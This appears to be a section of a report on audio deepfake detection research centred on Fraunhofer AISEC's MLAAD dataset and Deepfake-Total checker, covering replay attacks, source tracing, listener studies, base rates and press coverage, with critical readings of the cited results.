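No published study appears to have tested the pairing for shortcuts directly. The closest evidence concerns source tracing, or identifying the system that generated a fake. In *Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems*, Klein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used MLAAD together with M-AILABS and sorted the fake voices into 75 groups to keep training and test voices separate. They had to drop two vocoders because most of the clips from each fell into a single voice group. Their best classifier also confused systems whose voices overlapped, labeling 38 percent of FastPitch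 clips as a version of Tacotron 2. They conclude that the classifier was picking up voice information. This shows that voice and generator are correlated within MLAAD, but not that detectors use voices to tell MLAAD from M-AILABS.

The risk depends on how researchers use the data. *Attention-based Mixture of Experts for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes detectors that were trained on several datasets, including MLAAD paired with English speech from M-AILABS, and then tested on the same pairing. A shortcut learned in training would raise the score on such a test. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) used the two collections only for testing, with 15,000 files drawn about equally from each. This is safer because a detector that has never trained on the pairing can't have learned its peculiarities.

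### Differences between languages

El Kheir and colleagues used MLAAD to compare equal error rates (EERs) across 23 languages. For detectors trained on CodecFake, a set of fakes from recent systems that generate speech as audio tokens, the gap between the easiest and hardest language was 25 to 31 percentage points. German was the hardest, with EERs of 29 to 36 percent. Maltese, Bulgarian and Estonian were consistently easy, which the researchers take as a sign that the fake voices in those languages still have audible or measurable flaws.

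The pattern changes with the detector. The EER for Irish was about 6 percent with two of the front ends and 43 percent with another. When the detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019 instead, the EER for Swahili was around 15 percent with the wav2vec 2.0 versions and about 2 percent with two other front ends. M-AILABS has no Irish, Maltese or Swahili, so these figures also depend on which real speech the fakes are compared with. They don't show that one language is inherently safer than another.

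### Playing fakes through a loudspeaker

The group has also used MLAAD to study fakes that are played aloud and recorded again. For *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Müller, Kawa and colleagues took fakes from four MLAAD models in six languages, and real speech in the same languages from M-AILABS. They played both aloud and recorded them with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, making 240 real and 240 fake recordings with each combination. The resulting dataset, ReplayDF, has 132.5 hours of audio.

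| Detector | EER, original files | EER, re-recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| RawPC | 32.1% | 43.9% |
| RawNet2 | 25.9% | 43.1% |
| RawGAT-ST | 19.8% | 40.2% |
| TCM | 13.3% | 37.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0, public version | 10.6% | 24.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, retrained on ODSS | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| the same, with simulated rooms in training | 2.2% | 11.1% |

ODSS, another collection of synthetic speech, gave the best results of the five training sets the researchers tried. For the last row, they measured how each recording setup changes a sound and applied the same changes to the training clips. This helped, but the measurements came from the same setups used in the test. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's room and equipment would probably do worse.

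ReplayDF was also the hardest of the 13 test sets that El Kheir and colleagues used. Its average EERs ranged from 41.6 to 47.5 percent, depending on the front end.

### Tracing a fake to its source

A detector may show that a recording is fake without showing where it came from. The stated aim of *MLAAD for Source Tracing* (Müller, 2024) is to find out whether several fakes on social media came from the same text-to-speech model. A shared model could point to a coordinated disinformation campaign, and identifying it could help hold the developers of cloning tools accountable. But many people can use the same public model, so a match does not identify a person.

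Fraunhofer's work on this began before MLAAD, with a paper on ASVspoof 2019 data. Müller, Dieckmann and Williams (2022), in *Attacker Attribution of Audio Deepfakes*, define an "attacker" as a particular speech-generation setup, including its architecture, training data and settings. They look for a signature *f*, computed from a waveform *W*, such that

*f*(*W*₁) ≈ *f*(*W*₂) if and only if *W*₁ and *W*₂ come from the same attacker.

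Their first signature consisted of 16 simple measurements, such as pitch, loudness, duration and small irregularities in the voice. A classifier using these measurements picked the right one of 20 sources (19 attackers and real speech) 57 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. For the second signature, they trained a recurrent neural network to turn each clip into 256 numbers, so that clips from the same attacker are close together. With these numbers, accuracy rose to 97.1 percent.

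The high figure applies only to attackers that the network had trained on. The researchers held back four others, and the network grouped their clips fairly well, but less tightly than those of known attackers. The average variance within each attacker's clips, where lower means tighter grouping, was 0.46 for the held-back attackers, compared with 0.19 for known attackers and 0.83 for the simple measurements. The paper does not mention trimming silence, and pause lengths differ between ASVspoof systems, so some of the signature may come from the pauses.

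MLAAD offers many more systems to trace, and newer ones. Klein and colleagues at the voice-security company Pindrop built the first source-tracing protocol on it. Their classifiers identify a system's acoustic model and vocoder, so they can still recognize familiar components in a new system. Their best classifier had an average F1 score of 93.3 percent for the vocoder and 82.3 percent for the acoustic model.

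In November 2024 Müller published an official division of MLAAD into training, development and evaluation parts, which researchers could use for a special session on source tracing at Interspeech 2025, a major speech conference. Several groups have since built on the dataset:

- Falez, Marteau and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Deepfake Source Tracing using Multi-Attribute Open-Set Identification and Verification*, trained partly on this division and set two tasks that allow for unknown systems. In one, the classifier gets a few reference clips from each system. The other is modelled on checking a speaker's identity.
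- *Multilingual Source Tracing of Speech Deepfakes* (2025) tests whether tracing works across languages. No model in MLAAD covers every language, so a classifier could mistake a language for a generator. The benchmark therefore uses a more balanced selection in six languages.
- *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) trained mainly on MLAAD, using 41 generators, and treated real speech as an extra class that appeared only in the evaluation. With no real speech in training, the difference between MLAAD and M-AILABS could not become a shortcut.

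### Teaching, licence and downloads

Fraunhofer AISEC's *MLAAD-tiny* is a much smaller version for classes and quick experiments. It takes up about 4 gigabytes, small enough for the free online notebooks that many courses use. It contains about 6,000 real English clips from M-AILABS and 6,400 fakes, 100 from each of 64 systems. The fakes are in English for training and German for testing. Since all the real clips are in English, students can't calculate a German EER without adding real German speech.

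The full dataset is free to download, but users must share their contact details. Since v8, the group has published it under CC BY-NC 4.0, a licence that allows only non-commercial use. The *MLAAD* page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, has shown 56,121 downloads in one month. The number of users is probably much smaller, since one person or program can download the data many times.

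## Deepfake-Total: the public checker, the listening game and their press coverage

Deepfake-Total is a free website where anyone can check a suspicious recording. Müller developed and maintains it at Fraunhofer AISEC. The site also hosts a game in which people try to tell real speech from fake, and the group has published two studies of the players' answers.

### From upload to score

A visitor uploads an audio file of up to 20 megabytes or pastes a link to a video on YouTube, X or Instagram, then sets a start and end time for the part to analyse. In August 2026 Fraunhofer AISEC allowed at most 90 seconds, down from 120 a year earlier.

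The detector splits the chosen segment into 3.23-second slices and scores each one from 0 (authentic) to 100 (fake). A gauge called the Fake-O-Meter shows the average, and another click opens a chart of the scores over time. In his description of the site, *Deepfake Total*, Müller mentions several detectors that each return a score. But the result page for one video, Fraunhofer AISEC's *Teenager Can 'Delay' Her Voice*, gives the average from a single model named after the site.

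The average can hide a short fake. Suppose someone inserts ten seconds of synthetic speech into a real interview, and a journalist checks 90 seconds of it, or about 28 slices. If the 25 real slices score 5 and the three fake ones score 95, the average is

(25 × 5 + 3 × 95) / 28 ≈ 15.

The Fake-O-Meter would look reassuring, but the chart would show a steep peak about ten seconds wide. With these scores, fake speech would have to fill half the segment to raise the average to 50. The journalist could rerun the analysis on only the ten seconds under the peak, which would give an average of 95. A fake passage outside the chosen segment doesn't affect the score, so a long recording needs several runs.

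The result page presents the average as the probability that the soundtrack is a deepfake. For the interview above, that would be 15 percent, although the recording certainly contains a fake. Even with a single speaker and no splicing, a score of 80 means an 80 percent probability only if about 80 percent of the recordings with that score are fake, and the page gives no evidence that they are.

According to the Deepfake-Total website, the results are experimental and current detectors adapt poorly to new deepfakes, which is the problem the group demonstrated in 2022. The website also advises users to look at the chart because a recording may contain several speakers or sounds other than speech. The detector does not use the picture, the file name or the recording date. It does not flag a human impersonator, because the impersonator's voice is real.

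A low score can't prove that a recording is what it seems to be, because real clips that somebody has lightly edited or taken out of context contain no synthetic speech to detect. The online magazine Fraunhofer InnoVisions reported in October 2026, in *Die Suche nach der Wahrheit*, that most manipulated media are still of this kind.

The front page offers to analyse suspicious files and "automatically share them with the security community", without naming the recipients. The site is hosted in Germany, but users can't tell from that who receives the files. A journalist with a leaked recording or a source to protect would be wise to assume that an upload won't stay private.

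### Deutsche Welle's test

The German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) has compared the site with two other free tools. For DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*, Julia Bayer and Anna Schild assembled ten samples in August 2025. Some were fully synthetic, some mixed real and synthetic speech, and others were real recordings that the testers had found on social media or made themselves. The samples covered several languages and included male and female voices. The testers converted them all to MP3 so that every tool received the same format.

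| Tool | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-Total | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Hiya, from a US company | 4 | 3 | 3 |

They could not produce a similar count for the third tool, the University at Buffalo's DeepFake-O-Meter. It offers six audio detectors, and their estimates for the same clip sometimes ranged from 0.1 to 99 percent.

Ten samples are far too few to rank the detectors. One that gets seven out of ten right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). The article also does not separate missed fakes from false alarms, which have very different consequences for a newsroom. DW discloses ties to both developers in the table: Fraunhofer is a long-standing research partner, and Hiya's detector is built into a verification platform that DW helped develop. According to Fraunhofer InnoVisions, DW's current joint project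 on audio deepfakes is with a different Fraunhofer institute, IDMT.

DW Innovation's practical observations are more useful than the score. The testers liked the chart, but warned that users who look only at the gauge could miss a partly synthetic recording. They could not tell which languages or voices the detector handles best, and found no clear account of what happens to users' data. They recommend finding the earliest, highest-quality upload of a recording, because sharing and editing weaken the traces that detectors use.

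### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. An example of an accurate detector is the one people competed against in the group's 2026 listening study, which was 94.5 percent accurate. It may not be the same detector that scores uploads.

Suppose a broadcaster scans 20,000 recordings, of which 1 in 100 is fake, with a detector that correctly classifies 94.5 percent of both the fakes and the real recordings. It flags 189 of the 200 fakes, but also 1,089 of the 19,800 real recordings (5.5 percent). Only about 15 percent of the 1,278 flagged recordings are fake.

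In general, if a share *p* of the recordings is fake and the detector has accuracy *a* on both classes, the share of alarms that are right is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

With *a* at 94.5 percent, this comes to 66 percent when 1 recording in 10 is fake, and 94.5 percent when half are. People usually go to Deepfake-Total because they suspect something, so fakes are probably much more common among its uploads than 1 in 100. Automatic screening of phone calls or social media would be closer to the example. The calculation also assumes that the 94.5 percent holds for unfamiliar recordings, where detectors often do much worse.

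### The listening game

In Fraunhofer AISEC's *Can you spot the audio Deepfake?*, a player hears one clip at a time and decides whether it is real or fake. The game then shows the right answer and a detector's classification of the same clip. Players can continue for as long as they like.

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) analysed the first round of data, and *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated the study with newer fakes.

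| | 2021 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Systems behind the fakes | 13 | 138 |
| Minimum rounds per player | 10 | 5 |
| Source of real clips | ASVspoof 2019 | LJSpeech, In-the-Wild, ASVspoof 5 |
| Human accuracy on fakes | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Human accuracy on real speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Detector accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

In both studies the game was designed to play a real clip half the time. When it played a fake, it favoured the systems that had fooled the most people. A system that players had detected with accuracy *acc* got the weight

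*w* = 1 − *acc* / (1 + ε),

where ε is a small number, 0.03 in the 2021 study, that keeps the weight above zero. A system that players detect 50 percent of the time thus comes up about 13 times as often as one they detect 99 percent of the time. This avoids wasting rounds on obvious fakes, but it means that the accuracy on fakes is not a plain average over the systems.

Players improved with practice. Among people who played at least 20 rounds in the 2021 study, accuracy rose from 67 percent in the first ten rounds to 80 percent and then levelled off. In 2026, players got 67 percent right in their first five rounds and 71 percent after more than 15. The results for age, native language and IT experience differed between the two years. In 2021, older players did worse, native English speakers did slightly better than others, and IT experience made no difference. In 2026, age and native language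 hardly mattered, while people who rated themselves IT experts scored about 4 percentage points higher than the rest.

Players in 2026 had the most trouble with commercial systems, detecting 61.3 percent of their fakes. These systems include products of Resemble AI, for which Müller also works. Players detected 65.9 percent of fakes from systems based on audio tokens, the next hardest group, and 75.4 percent of those from older text-to-speech designs.

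#### The machine opponent

The detector's accuracy is almost the same in both studies, but the 2021 figure is misleading. Müller and colleagues reported that a detector reached 95 percent by using the silence shortcut in ASVspoof 2019. They also tested a RawNet2 detector on clips without the silence at either end. It performed about as well as the human players, and both were only 50 to 60 percent accurate on two advanced text-to-speech systems. Müller and Choong use 95.5 percent as their 2021 baseline and do not mention the shortcut, but the detector presumably relied on it to reach that figure. If so, the machine's lead over people in 2021 came mostly from the shortcut, and the 2026 detector is a real improvement.

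The abstract of the 2026 paper also overstates how consistent the new detector is. It gives accuracy as over 94.5 percent "across all conditions", but 94.5 percent is the average. The body reports 83.7 percent for the audio-token systems and 84.7 percent for diffusion models, which generate speech by gradually removing noise. The detector was trained on public and internal data, and most of the fakes in the game came from MLAAD. Müller and Choong do not say whether the training data included the systems that produced the game's fakes, so the result may not show how well the detector handles systems it was not trained on.

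### Do people now distrust real speech?

Müller and Choong interpret the drop in accuracy on real clips, from 72.7 to 64.1 percent, as a "skepticism shift", meaning that people can still hear the flaws in fakes but have become more suspicious of all recordings. They warn that real recordings could lose their value as evidence in journalism and in court, even when no deepfake is involved. The drop is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on overall accuracy is below one percentage point in both studies.

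Growing suspicion by itself would have had another effect, however. People who call more of everything "fake" wrongly reject more real clips but also catch more fakes. Here the accuracy on fakes fell slightly. Signal detection theory, a standard method in perception research, separates a listener's ability from a tendency to give one answer. It measures ability as

*d*′ = *z*(accuracy on fakes) + *z*(accuracy on real clips),

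where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Applied to the two studies' overall figures, *d*′ fell from 1.21 to 0.92. Had it stayed at 1.21 while accuracy on real clips dropped to 64.1 percent, accuracy on fakes would have risen to about 80 percent. So the 2026 players were worse at telling the two kinds of clip apart, and only slightly more inclined to answer "fake".

Better fakes could explain this, since people who know that a machine can sound perfectly natural have good reason to doubt a natural-sounding clip. But the real clips also changed. In 2021 they were all clean studio recordings from ASVspoof 2019, while many of the 2026 clips came from *In-the-Wild*, where noise and compression can make real speech sound odd.

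A second new source, LJSpeech, causes a different problem. It consists of one woman reading aloud, and developers have trained many text-to-speech systems on her voice. Players therefore hear similar voices in real and fake clips, and the game gives them the correct answer after each round. The released judgments, *human perception audio deepfake 2026* (2026), begin with a player who correctly identified fakes from LJSpeech-trained systems in rounds 2 and 5, then answered "fake" in round 6 on hearing the real woman. One case isn't proof, but it shows how feedback could teach players to distrust a particular voice without changing their attitude to recordings in general.

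The mix of clips may also have encouraged the answer "fake". Overall accuracy in 2026 was 68.7 percent, much closer to the figure for fakes than to the one for real speech. That is only possible if real clips made up about 35 percent of the judgments, instead of the intended half:

0.35 × 64.1 + 0.65 × 71.2 ≈ 68.7.

Players who noticed that most clips were fake would have scored better by favouring that answer. The 2021 proportion of fakes can't be calculated in the same way, because accuracy was almost identical for real and fake clips.

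The 2026 players also had less practice, averaging 20 rounds each compared with 32 in 2021. Müller and Choong acknowledge that their players were self-selected, and cite a 2025 listening study by San Segundo and colleagues in which people tended to judge clips as real. Players also know in advance that the game includes deepfakes, so it is a poor measure of how much people trust a voice message from a friend.

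Growing distrust could explain the drop, but harder real clips could account for much or even all of it. Anyone can check this by comparing accuracy on real clips from In-the-Wild with accuracy on cleaner recordings, since the released data include the source of each real clip. A stronger test would be to play the 2021 clips to new listeners, in the original proportions.

### What the press uses the work for

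Journalists mostly turn to Müller for expert comment. He lists appearances in more than a dozen outlets, including the broadcasters ZDF and ARD, the *Financial Times*, *Die ZEIT* and the fact-checking service of the news agency dpa.

DW's *Fact check* (August 14, 2024) is a typical example. It dealt with recordings in which Barack Obama seemed to suggest that Democrats were behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Müller explained that audio fakes are harder to recognize than video because listeners have fewer clues, such as whether sound and picture match. DW recommended the listening game for practice and Deepfake-Total as one of several checks, but warned that such tools make mistakes. The verdict on the Obama recordings came from NewsGuard, a US organization that monitors misinformation, which had used other detection tools, consulted a forensics expert and asked Obama's spokesperson.

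In March 2025 the technology site Basic Thinking also recommended Deepfake-Total to German readers. Its article *So kannst du Audio-Deepfakes erkennen* (2025) described the tool's score as the likelihood that a recording is fake. DW had described the score in much the same way, so Deepfake-Total's questionable wording has spread along with the recommendation.

Fraunhofer AISEC has published its own check of a well-known clip in which the British prime minister Keir Starmer appears to admit to deceiving his constituents. When the institute ran the clip through Deepfake-Total, the gauge turned red. This shows that the site can catch a widely circulated fake, but without a comparable test on real recordings of Starmer, it doesn't show how reliably a red gauge indicates a fake.

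save.ch's *When you call* (2025), published in a Swiss security trade journal that November, also mentions the Starmer case. The journal reprinted the article from Fraunhofer's magazine, and a Fraunhofer press officer wrote it, so it is publicity rather than independent reporting. It describes the 2021 listening study and quotes Müller as saying the AI's success rate is "well over 95%", but it does not mention that the detector's 95 percent in that study depended on the silence shortcut.

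The same article describes an attempted fraud at Ferrari in which a caller used the chief executive's voice. A manager exposed the caller by asking a question that only the real chief executive could answer. Fraunhofer AISEC itself has demonstrated the risk to companies in the authorised security test where a cloned voice got past an insurer's voice login.
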